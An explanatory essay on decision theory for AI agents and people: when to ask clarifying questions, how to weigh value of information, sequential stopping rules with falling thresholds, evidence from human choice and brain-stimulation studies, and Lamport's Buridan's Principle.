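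Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on four tasks using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have replaced. In the first, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100 by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess scored 1. In the second, it had to identify a patient's illness from 15 possibilities, and a correct diagnosis scored 10. In the third, it saw a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it had to buy a product after the researchers removed details from the shopping request, such as the brand and size of a T-shirt.

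They compared the new procedure with agents that never asked, agents that asked a fixed number of questions, agents told to ask when unsure, and agents that asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The number of questions and the threshold had to be tuned for each task and each cost of asking. The new procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points.

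One pair of examples shows how the stakes affected the number of questions. In an animal game, the agent using the new procedure stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure of "alpaca", and was right. An agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions and gave the same answer. In a medical diagnosis, the agent with the threshold stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome, and was wrong. The agent using the new procedure asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, so they are weak evidence of how often it does better.

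"Matched" here includes scoring slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 and a small penalty per question, the procedure scored 14.14 on a combination of animal games and diagnoses, while an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. With a larger penalty, the procedure scored 0.52 on the shopping task, while an agent that never asked scored 0.54.

The procedure had a bigger problem when Dong and colleagues raised the penalty per question further, using Gemini on the games and diagnoses. At a penalty of 0.10, the procedure scored 1.38 and the best rival scored 2.28. At 0.20, the procedure scored −0.96, although asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent that accurately estimated the value of its questions could expect to do at least as well as one that never asked. Gemini therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help, and that error lowers the score most when the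 penalty is high.

The researchers describe the method as parameter-free, but someone still has to decide how many points a correct diagnosis and a minute of the user's time are worth. The method applies the same penalty to every question, though a user may find the tenth more annoying than the first. The agent also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, as with the robot that had to drop an object before checking for a building.

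### Acting first and accepting corrections

Dong and colleagues' agent has to get everything right before it acts, but a user can often look at the result and say what is wrong with it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR that includes the possibility of such feedback in the calculation.

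Suppose a user asks for a blue chart, and the agent thinks navy is 52% likely to be the right colour and sky blue 48%. A chart in the right colour is worth 100 points. Asking first loses 2 points and leads to the right chart, for a score of 98. If the agent draws the chart in navy without asking, there is a 52% chance that the user accepts it, for a score of 100. Otherwise the user has to look at the wrong chart and write a correction, which deducts 3 points, and the agent redraws it for a score of 97. Drawing first scores 98.56 on average, so the agent should do that instead of asking.

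Asking is the wrong choice here, even though the options are almost tied and the answer is worth 48 points, because a correction supplies the same answer and the user has to give it only when the agent guesses wrong. In general, asking first is better only when the loss from asking is less than the probability of a wrong guess multiplied by the loss from a correction. This is Chow's rule with the loss from a correction in place of the loss from a mistake. A permanent deletion can't be corrected, so the rule must use the full loss from the mistake.

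REVOIR has a language model write several guesses at what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. For each proposed question, it simulates an answer under every guess and estimates how good the agent's next action would be. The value of acting immediately includes the expected value of a second attempt after a correction. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value after subtracting the burden on the user.

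Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this on questions with several valid readings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which was made in 1947 and remade in 1994. A language model played the user. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a generous allowance for words, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked more questions when it could be corrected, 9.9 instead of 3.9, because its rule didn't account for the possibility that a correction might take less effort.

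With this model, the calculation mainly reduced the user's effort and improved the answers very little. When the first answer was final, REVOIR and ReAct both scored 0.54 out of 1 with about four questions. ReAct is a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides when to ask. When corrections were possible, both scored about 0.57, but REVOIR needed 2.7 questions and corrections in total, compared with 5.1 for ReAct.

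The difference was larger on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask useful questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, which cut its lead roughly in half.

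REVOIR with examples also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked, presumably because it made better use of the answers when choosing a plan. It had to ask all its questions before starting work, which put it at a disadvantage against agents that could ask while working.

Giving ordinary agents more time to reason did not make them ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. The researchers conclude that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer based on its first interpretation, rather than to check whether that interpretation was right. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions at any setting and almost none when it expected corrections.

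Asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead listed the actors from four versions of the story. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation works when the user only has to read the result, but an agent asked to delete a backup shouldn't act on every interpretation of the request.

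Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Nine people reviewed a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user's verdict in 72 of 89 cases. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might accept more imperfect answers and send fewer corrections. In a separate test, the simulated user gave unhelpful replies, such as "just go with your best guess", to a fifth of the questions. REVOIR still gave the best answers when it had only one attempt, even though its own model of the user didn't include this behaviour.

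### The most informative question and the most useful one

A popular alternative is to ask the question that should reduce the agent's uncertainty most. Information gain measures this reduction in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. But some uncertainty has little effect on the outcome.

Suppose an agent is booking a train. The user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat loses 1 point. There is also a 10% chance that the user has a meeting at nine and would need the early train to get there in time. Missing the meeting loses 100 points, and taking the early train instead of the later one loses 15. If the agent doesn't ask, it books the later train, because an expected loss of 10 points is better than a certain loss of 15.

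| Question | Information gain | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle? | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do you have a meeting at nine? | 0.47 bits | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The seat question reduces uncertainty roughly twice as much as the meeting question, but the meeting question is worth 17 times as much. An agent that chose its question by how close its options were would also wrongly ask about the seat, because the two seats are exactly tied and the two trains are 5 points apart.

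Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximising information gain is a special case of their method. If they replace the quality of the result with the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the user's real intention, the value of a question becomes its information gain. Information gain is therefore the right measure when the agent's only job is to report accurate probabilities about what the user means, but most agents also have to act on what they learn.

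One version of REVOIR maximised information gain instead of using the original objective. With Llama-3.1-8B and only one attempt at an answer, the original scored up to 0.553, using 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked as many as 9 questions and never scored above 0.540. The difference in quality is small, but the extra questions burden the user. When users could send corrections, the information-gain version's best score was slightly higher, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6.

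Information gain still has two advantages. It doesn't require anyone to assign a number to how bad a missed meeting would be, and it can favour a question that is useful only in combination with another. REVOIR can miss such questions because, like Dong and colleagues' agent, it plans only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest planning further ahead.

### When to ask during a long task

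An agent that works through dozens of steps also has to decide when to ask. If it asks at the start, it may bother the user about something it would have found in a file two steps later, but if it waits, it may have to throw away work based on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the delay matters.

They took 84 tasks from which some necessary detail was missing. The tasks came from three collections: short jobs with software tools, office work at a simulated company, and repairs to real computer code. The missing detail was usually one of four kinds:

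- the goal, such as the file format the user wanted
- an input, such as the location of the data
- a constraint, such as a date range
- context, meaning background knowledge about the task

The agents could not ask for the missing detail. The researchers inserted it in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model normally needed with complete instructions. For comparison, some runs had complete instructions from the start and others never received the detail. This design tests how useful an answer is at a given moment, separately from whether the agent notices that it needs one. The study included more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the tool tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2.

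The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the detail | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
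| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the steps was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it after 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it after 70% gave none. Learning the inputs had a smaller initial benefit, which lasted until about halfway through the task.

Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing fact. If 60% of a fact's value depends on steps the agent has already taken and can't undo, learning it now can provide at most 40% of that value. A goal affects almost every step. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance all three models chose JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When a message halfway through asked for CSV, two of them had to discard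 three to five actions. By 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

A missing input affects fewer steps, and the agent can often find it without help. When a task mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, agents listed the tables and looked through them until they found the right one. Asking would have saved some searching, but it wasn't necessary. An agent usually can't find a user's preferred file format on its own, so it should ask about it before building anything.

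It is harder to judge when to ask about constraints. In the tool tasks, constraints made no difference to success even when the agent knew them from the start. In code repair, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they received the constraint early, 68% when they received it late, and 56% without it. The researchers recommend settling constraints before work begins, because applying them afterwards can introduce new errors. In one budget report, agents that learned late that all figures should be in thousands sometimes made rounding mistakes while converting them. The study had too few tasks with missing context to show when an agent should ask about context.

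The paper's summary claims that asking for any kind of clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this, since agents did better with even the latest messages about goals, inputs and constraints than with no message. This may be partly because some repairs took only one step, so all five messages, including the nominally late ones, arrived at the same time. In the tool tasks, agents did succeed less often with a very late message about an input than with no message (25% against 33%), but with 28 combinations of task and model, that is a difference of about two successes. The office tasks provide little evidence either way, because agents succeeded in at most 29% of them even with complete instructions.

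The clearest statistical evidence is that early messages helped reliably only when the task would have failed without the missing goal or constraint, and only up to 30% of the way through it.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask questions during 300 sessions of office work. Each task lacked a detail, and the prompt told the model that critical information might be missing and that it should ask the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude typically came too late to help with a missing goal but early enough to help with a missing input.

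The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because it asked nothing in almost half of the sessions where something was missing. It did average 1.7 questions in the sessions where it asked, while Claude never asked more than one. Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. Better questions might explain the gap, but so might any other difference between the two models.

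## Deciding when to stop gathering information

Sometimes one reply is enough to decide, as when a user says which folder to delete. Other information arrives gradually, and the agent has to decide after each piece whether to wait for more. Suppose an agent is choosing between two database settings. It can speed-test either one, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points. After each pair of runs, one per setting, it can run another pair or choose a setting.

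### The price of resolving a small gap

The true gap here is the difference between the two settings' long-run average scores, which the agent doesn't know. If it runs each setting n times, the difference it observes between the averages will typically miss the true gap by 10 × √(2/n). A draw from a bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean 5% of the time. For the worse setting to come out ahead only 5% of the time, the true gap must therefore be 1.645 times the typical miss, which gives

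n = 2 × (1.645 × 10 / gap)²

An agent that picks between two settings at random chooses the worse one half the time. Testing cuts that to 5%, which lowers the average loss by 45% of the gap between the settings.

| True gap | Runs of each setting | Average loss avoided | Most that a pair of runs can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 541 | 0.45 | 0.00083 |
| 0.1 | 54,100 | 0.045 | 0.00000083 |

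A gap one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many runs to resolve, and resolving it avoids only one-tenth as much loss, which illustrates Fredkin's paradox. The most the agent can give up for each pair of runs and still break even therefore falls by a factor of 1,000.

Similar arithmetic applies to an agent that runs its language model repeatedly and counts how often each command is picked. If the model picks one command in 52% of runs and another in 48%, the agent needs about 1,700 runs for a 95% chance that the first command gets the higher count. That count doesn't establish whether the command is right.

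### Lower bounds and the indifference zone

Statisticians have proved lower bounds on the average number of observations that any method needs to keep its error rate below a given level. The proofs compare the real situation with the most similar one in which the other option is better. If the true gap is 1, the gap in that second situation is practically zero but favors the other option.

To tell the two situations apart, the agent needs data that are much more likely in one than in the other. The usual measure of this evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. A method that errs at most 5% of the time in either situation must collect at least 2.65 units of it on average. Each pair of runs provides gap²/(4 × 10²) units, or 1/400 when the gap is 1, so the agent needs at least 1,060 pairs on average. The earlier figure of 541 is lower because it comes from a plan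 designed for a gap of 1, which would err more often if the gap were smaller.

The bound also grows with the inverse square of the gap, so no testing method avoids the problem. If the two settings are exactly equal, the bound is infinite. An agent told to test until it is 95% sure, however small the gap, might never stop.

One remedy is to decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter, an approach the statistician Robert Bechhofer developed in the 1950s. The designer sets an indifference zone, the range of gaps small enough that either choice is acceptable. With a zone of 5 points, the formula gives 22 runs of each setting. The agent then picks the better setting at least 95% of the time if the true gap is 5 points or more. It may err more often if the gap is smaller, but each mistake loses less than 5 points. The average loss is greatest, at about half a point, when the true gap is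 about 2.3 points and the agent is wrong 23% of the time.

The designer has to set the zone according to what the user cares about, and halving the zone quadruples the number of runs. A fixed plan also wastes runs when the gap turns out to be large. If one setting is 30 points faster, the agent will see this after a few pairs but will still complete all 22.

### Sampling until the evidence reaches a boundary

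In sequential sampling, the agent checks the evidence as it arrives and stops when it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the basic version in the 1940s. Suppose the agent knows that one of two settings is exactly 1 point better but not which one. It keeps a running total of the first setting's lead over the second and stops when either is 294 points ahead. At that point, the leader is 95% likely to be the better setting.

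On average, the total moves 1 point per pair towards the better setting. It finishes 294 points towards the better setting 95% of the time and 294 points towards the worse one 5% of the time, which averages to 265 points towards the better setting. At 1 point per pair, the agent needs about 265 pairs on average. This is roughly half of the 541 in the fixed plan, because the agent stops early whenever the results are lopsided.

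The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe human choices, is a continuous version of this procedure. Evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed that depends on how much the options differ, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. Raising the boundaries makes choices slower and more accurate. In the simplest version, the boundaries stay at the same height however long the person deliberates.

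### When the boundary should fall

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) studied a person who loses a constant amount of utility for each moment of deliberation. They found that the best boundary depends on what the person believes, before deliberating, about the size of the gap between the options.

Suppose the database agent knows that one setting is 1 point better, but not which one, and the scores are level after 500 pairs. It can only conclude that noise has hidden the difference. It faces the same problem as at the start and is just as unsure, so it should require the same lead as before. The best boundary is therefore constant, as in the tiger problem, where the agent waits for a lead of two growls however many it has already heard.

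*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that the thresholds stay constant as long as the difference between the settings has only two possible values, even if the agent doesn't know its exact size. For example, the first setting could be either 10 points better or 4 points worse.

Usually an agent doesn't know how far apart its options are. Fudenberg and colleagues model this with a bell-curve belief about each option's value, so the gap could be large or close to zero. In this model, level scores after 500 pairs suggest that the settings are about equally good, so the agent has little to lose by picking either and should stop. As it gathers more evidence, the estimated gap it needs before committing falls steadily towards zero.

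The boundary on the evidence falls for two reasons. Each new observation changes the agent's estimate less than the one before, and if no option has pulled ahead after a long time, that suggests the options are nearly tied. Bather separated these effects in earlier work by studying an agent that knows the size of the gap but not how clear its evidence will be. Only the first reason applies to that agent, and its boundary eventually falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time spent. When the agent doesn't know the gap either, the boundary falls faster, in proportion to 1/t.

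The total evidence needed can rise for a while even as the estimated gap needed falls. A lead of 20 points after 2 pairs suggests a large gap, but the same lead after 200 pairs suggests a tiny one. The agent may therefore demand a larger total lead at 20 pairs than at 2, although it would settle for a smaller average lead per pair. For long deliberations, Fudenberg and colleagues give a simple approximation to the boundary on total evidence:

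b(t) ≈ 1 / (2c × (1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here c is the penalty for each unit of time spent, σ₀ is the initial uncertainty about the value of each option, and α is the noise in the evidence. A higher c lowers the boundary, and a higher σ₀ raises it. One example in the paper compares a choice between two houses with a choice between two lunches, where the gap between the options is the same. People should spend longer on the houses, because houses vary more in value and one could turn out to be far better than the other.

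This theory predicts that quick choices will be right more often than slow ones, on average. People who choose when to stop will stop early when the evidence is clear, and it tends to be clear when the gap between the options is large. The slow choices are mostly near-ties, so they tend to be less accurate even though they are made with more information. If the agent's initial beliefs are accurate, a long pause is therefore a sign that its final choice is less reliable, but also that a mistake will probably matter less.

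Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, also found that the boundary should fall, and they extended the analysis to a series of choices. Someone with many choices to make in a fixed time gives up later rewards by lingering over the current choice. Each unit of time spent deliberating then reduces net reward by c plus the average reward per unit of time, so the boundary should fall faster. It should fall fastest when the options are generally good, because each minute of delay postpones more reward. A software agent with a queue of valuable tasks should therefore settle its near-ties sooner than one with nothing else to do.

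For an isolated choice in this model, only the difference in value between the two options matters, not how good each one is. This changes if extra reward brings diminishing satisfaction. Tajima and colleagues show that an agent with such preferences can't use one boundary on the difference alone and must also consider how good each option is.

### Whether people lower their boundaries

Fudenberg and colleagues compared their theory with an experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs. The participants knew they would have to eat the food they picked in one randomly selected choice. For 36 of the 39, a boundary that fell over time described their choices and timing significantly better than a constant one. This comparison relies on the strong assumption that each person's ratings are the true values of the foods. Only 12 people were significantly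 quicker when they chose the food they had rated higher, and nobody was significantly slower.

In *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, Bhui (2019) avoided the problem of ratings by using dots on a screen. Some dots moved left, some moved right and the rest moved at random. Participants had to choose left or right, and earned 2 cents for every ten dots moving in the direction they chose, or 4 cents in the second half. When similar numbers of dots moved left and right, the choice was hard and little money depended on it. Bhui drew the number of dots moving each way from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7, and told participants about this distribution.

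A falling boundary best described the decisions of 21 of the 23 people analysed. For 16 of them, the best version was the approximation above, which has no separate setting for how fast the boundary falls. All the models predicted average accuracy and decision times about equally well, but a constant boundary predicted more very long deliberations than people actually had. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower for each extra second a decision took.

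These results have limited generality because the participants were Caltech students, who would already understand bell curves, and the comparison included only simple models. The most comprehensive earlier analysis, by Hawkins and colleagues in 2015, mainly favoured constant boundaries, although the best model varied a lot between studies. Bhui suggests that tying payment to difficulty gives people more reason to lower the boundary, which would explain some of the disagreement, though nobody has shown this yet.

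A falling boundary is also weak evidence that people stop at the best time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any boundary would be best for some pattern in how much a person's time is worth as they deliberate. So to show that a person stops too late, a researcher needs to know what that person's time is worth.

### Hesitation and deferral

People slow down as their options get closer in value, and Gonçalves cites evidence of this going back to 1951. But he shows that slowness is a poor measure of difficulty. A student who hands in an exam early, for example, may have found it easy or may have given up. In his model, a problem is complex if information about it arrives slowly compared with the noise. People should decide quickly when a problem is simple, because the answer soon becomes clear, and also when it is extremely complex, because finding the answer would take too long to be worthwhile.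 They should take longest over problems in between.

It is harder to say whether people spend too long on near-ties. Bhui describes an experiment by Oud and colleagues in which participants chose the larger of two sets of twinkling dots and earned more for larger sets. Deadlines tailored to each person raised participants' earnings, although the deadlines contained no information about the dots. This suggests they had been deliberating too long. But the improvement averaged only 15 cents, compared with an average payment of $18.29.

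Tajima and colleagues offer reasons why some slow choices may not be mistakes. A participant may have had too little practice to learn how much the options typically differ. In other experiments, people made a fixed number of choices with no time limit and then received one of the items they had picked. They gained nothing by hurrying, so taking a long time to choose between two equally attractive snacks wasn't necessarily irrational. There is therefore some evidence that people waste time, but it is modest and comes from choices that take seconds.

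People also put off choices. In *Choice Under Conflict*, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day clearance sale. They could buy now or wait and learn more about the models. The researchers varied what was on sale.

| Players on sale | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Sony at $99, well below list price | 66% | – | 34% |
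| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, also well below list price | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a second bargain made people more likely to buy nothing, even though the first, a Sony, was as good a deal as before. Adding a poor alternative didn't have this effect, so the number of options can't explain the delay. Tversky and Shafir attributed it to conflict, since people had no easy reason to prefer one bargain to the other.

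Some of those who waited may have had sensible reasons. Two bargains in one window might suggest that good deals are common, and a shopper who can't tell whether better sound is worth $70 might benefit from reading about it. But the sale lasted one day, so waiting probably meant losing both offers. Since 66% of people thought the Sony alone was worth buying immediately, it is hard to see why adding a second good offer should make so many of them leave with neither.

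### The subthalamic nucleus

Some neuroscientists think the subthalamic nucleus raises the decision boundary when options conflict. This small structure deep in the brain receives signals from the frontal cortex. According to a theory by Michael Frank, it temporarily holds back all responses, which gives a person time to gather more evidence.

Surgeons implant electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, is thought to disrupt normal activity there, and researchers can compare the same patient with the stimulation on and off. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, Jahanshahi (2013) reviews experiments in which Frank and colleagues had patients choose between options with different chances of reward. Some pairs were close, such as an 80% chance against a 70% chance, and others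 were easy to tell apart.

Healthy older people, patients who hadn't had surgery, and patients whose electrodes were turned off all slowed down for the close pairs. Patients with the stimulation on responded faster to the close pairs than to the easy ones. In a later study with 17 patients, Cavanagh and colleagues recorded a slow rhythm called theta activity over the front of the brain. In close choices, more theta activity normally went with a higher boundary, but it went with a lower one when the stimulation was on.

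The fast responses, which Jahanshahi describes as impulsive, were certainly abnormal but not necessarily bad choices. Someone who takes the 70% option instead of the 80% option loses only a tenth of a reward on average, so a quick pick may be sensible. Better evidence of harm comes from tests with moving dots, in which stimulation made patients faster but less accurate.

The theory seems to conflict with a falling boundary, because it holds that the brain raises its standard for the same choices in which Fudenberg and colleagues say it should drop. In *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict*, Ging-Jehli, Cavanagh and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to reconcile the two. They recorded activity in the subthalamic nucleus and two connected structures in 17 patients who were judging whether dots moved mainly left or right. The task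 varied two kinds of difficulty separately. In uncertain trials, fewer dots moved together. In conflict trials, the dots moved close to the vertical line that divided left from right, which tended to prompt both responses.

The best model had a boundary that started high and fell in every condition, but later and more slowly when there was conflict. More theta activity in the subthalamic nucleus went with a slower fall in high-conflict trials. The brain may therefore respond to conflict by delaying the fall of the boundary instead of raising it. Twenty-five students without neurological disorders behaved similarly in a version of the task. The brain recordings show only that the activity and the boundary varied together, not that one caused the other.

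Other results limit what the subthalamic nucleus can explain. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) showed 13 patients a series of pictures of a mouse facing left or right. The patients had to predict which way the mouse would run, knowing that it usually faced that way, and could answer whenever they liked. The researchers could therefore count how many pictures each patient saw before answering.

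The patients' strategies varied widely. One answered when the evidence for one side reached a certain threshold, however long that took. Another accepted weaker evidence as time passed. A third answered after two or three pictures, almost regardless of what they showed. Switching the stimulation on or off didn't change how steeply the patients' thresholds fell, how quickly they answered or how accurate they were. Leimbach and colleagues conclude that the stimulated structure isn't critical for lowering the threshold when there is no conflict, time pressure or reward. With 13 patients, the study could have missed a small effect.

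Jahanshahi's review also reports that stimulation improved the ability to stop a movement already begun in some studies, worsened it in others, and had little overall effect on several gambling tasks. The subthalamic nucleus probably contributes to hesitation in some close choices, but the evidence doesn't show that it controls pausing in general.

### A usable stopping rule

A software designer can combine three limits: a budget for the whole pause, a threshold that falls as evidence accumulates, and a deadline. Suppose each pair of runs subtracts 0.1 points, and the database agent initially estimates that the settings are equally good, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the difference between them.

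The value of perfect information sets the budget. By the formula given earlier, learning the true gap exactly would be worth 3.99 points at the outset. The agent can therefore cap its testing at 40 pairs, which would use up 4 points. It will rarely reach the cap if the other estimates are right, but without one, an agent that overestimates what it will learn might go on testing indefinitely.

After each pair, the agent updates its estimate of the gap. If s is its current standard deviation for the gap and n is the number of pairs so far, then 1/s² = 1/100 + n/200, where 200 is the variance of the noise in one paired comparison. The estimated gap is the average lead multiplied by 100/(100 + 200/n), which reduces the lead more when n is small because small samples are less reliable. For example, an average lead of 3 points after 10 pairs gives an estimated gap of 2.5.

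The agent then compares the estimated gap with two figures.

| Pairs so far | Standard deviation, s | Keep testing if the estimated gap is below | Stop if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Below the lower figure, the next pair is worth more than 0.1 points even if the agent commits right after it. The upper figure is the approximation by Fudenberg and colleagues, rewritten for the estimated gap as s⁴/(4 × 0.1 × 200). It is too high because it treats the evidence as a continuous stream and ignores that the agent learns less from later pairs. The best threshold lies between the two figures. Stopping anywhere in that range gives up at most 0.4 points, so the designer doesn't need to find the best threshold exactly.

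With an estimated gap of 2.5 points, the agent could reasonably continue after 10 pairs but should stop after 20. With an estimated gap of just over 1 point after 20 pairs, it should commit even though it is only 63% sure that it has the better setting. An agent that required 95% certainty would need an estimated gap of about 5 points at that stage, so it would keep gathering data to avoid a mistake that is probably small.

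If other valuable work is waiting, the designer should add the value of that work to the cost of each pair, as Tajima and colleagues do. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the upper figures. The rule also depends on each run providing new evidence. If the agent runs every test at night, when few people use the database, more tests will make it surer of the database's speed at night but add little evidence about its speed during the day.

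The deadline depends on outside events, such as the disk filling up at midnight or somebody else booking the room. It has to leave enough time to carry out the action. The threshold should fall further as the deadline approaches, because the agent has fewer chances left to learn anything. If the deadline arrives while the options are still close, the agent follows a fallback that its designer chose before the pause began.

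## Choosing when the tie remains

Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on something that varies continuously. A discrete decision has separate outcomes, such as left or right, with nothing in between. By his argument, even a fallback such as "if the options are still close at noon, take the first one" can't guarantee a choice by the deadline.

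### Lamport's argument

A donkey starts at a point x between two piles of hay, one at position 0 on a line and the other at position 1. Let A(x) be the donkey's position t seconds later. Lamport assumes that A is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the donkey's starting point makes only a tiny change in where it is after t seconds. A donkey that starts at a pile stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1.

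A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so for some starting points the donkey is still between the piles after t seconds. This holds for every t, even one long enough for the donkey to starve. These starting points form a range, because a donkey that starts very close to one of them ends up close to the same place. The proof doesn't depend on how the donkey decides.

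Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railroad crossing. If she arrives early enough, she has crossed the track when the train comes, and if she arrives after the train, she is still on the near side. Her position when the train reaches the crossing depends continuously on her arrival time, so some arrival times put her on the track. In practice she would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch between brake and accelerator. Lamport says nobody knows whether this causes real accidents, since investigators who have never heard of the problem are unlikely to find it.

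A rule for close cases, such as "pause if the gap is below 0.1", only moves the hesitation from a gap of 0 to somewhere near 0.1. The device now pauses at a gap of 0 and acts at a gap of 0.2, so by the same proof there are gaps in between for which it has done neither when time runs out. A further rule for gaps near 0.1 would have the same problem at its own threshold. So does a noon deadline, because if the agent settles on an option at almost exactly noon, something still has to determine whether it finished in time.

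A program that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem, because each stored bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges. The problem arises when a computer takes input from outside, such as a sensor reading or a signal that can arrive at any moment. Software can still have a milder version of it. If an agent pauses whenever the estimated gap between its options is below 0.1, and the estimate wobbles between 0.099 and 0.101, the agent will keep starting and abandoning its pause. A designer can prevent most of this with two thresholds, so that the agent starts treating the options as tied when the gap falls below 0.1 and stops only when the gap rises above 0.15.

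### Making long hesitation rare or harmless

Computer engineers met the problem in circuits that check whether another device has signalled for a response, which it does by raising a voltage from, say, 0 to 5 volts. If the computer checks while the voltage is rising, it may find 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as a 0 and others as a 1. It makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but it must do one or the other. Lamport thinks that some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the cause.

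Their solution was to give the circuit more time. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that it is still undecided falls exponentially as it waits, though it never reaches zero. Suppose a circuit makes a million of these decisions a second, and each nanosecond of waiting cuts the chance of indecision by a factor of 1,000. With one nanosecond to decide, it fails about 1,000 times a second. With three, it fails about every 17 minutes. With five, it fails about once in 32 years, so other parts will break first.

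Another approach is to make hesitation safe. In Lamport's example, a driver is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and could pass it on either side. If he keeps up his speed, he will hit the tree from some starting positions. He can avoid this by slowing down more the closer his path comes to the tree and stopping before he reaches it, though he might then sit there for a long time. Similarly, an agent moving a database can keep the old copy running until the new one works, so that a delay at any point does no damage.

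The proof depends on its assumption of continuity. Lamport rejects the objection that random vibrations would always knock a ball off a knife edge. Vibrations stop anyone from balancing the ball on purpose, he argues, but if it lands there by accident, a vibration is as likely to steady it as to topple it. Quantum mechanics is a more serious challenge, because some measurements can give only discrete results. Lamport considers a device that reads a signal from the spin of an electron, which always comes out "up" or "down". To get an answer within a fixed time, the device must confine the electron to a small region. The uncertainty principle then leaves some chance that the electron moves fast enough to pass between the two detectors. He admits he has no general argument for the quantum case.

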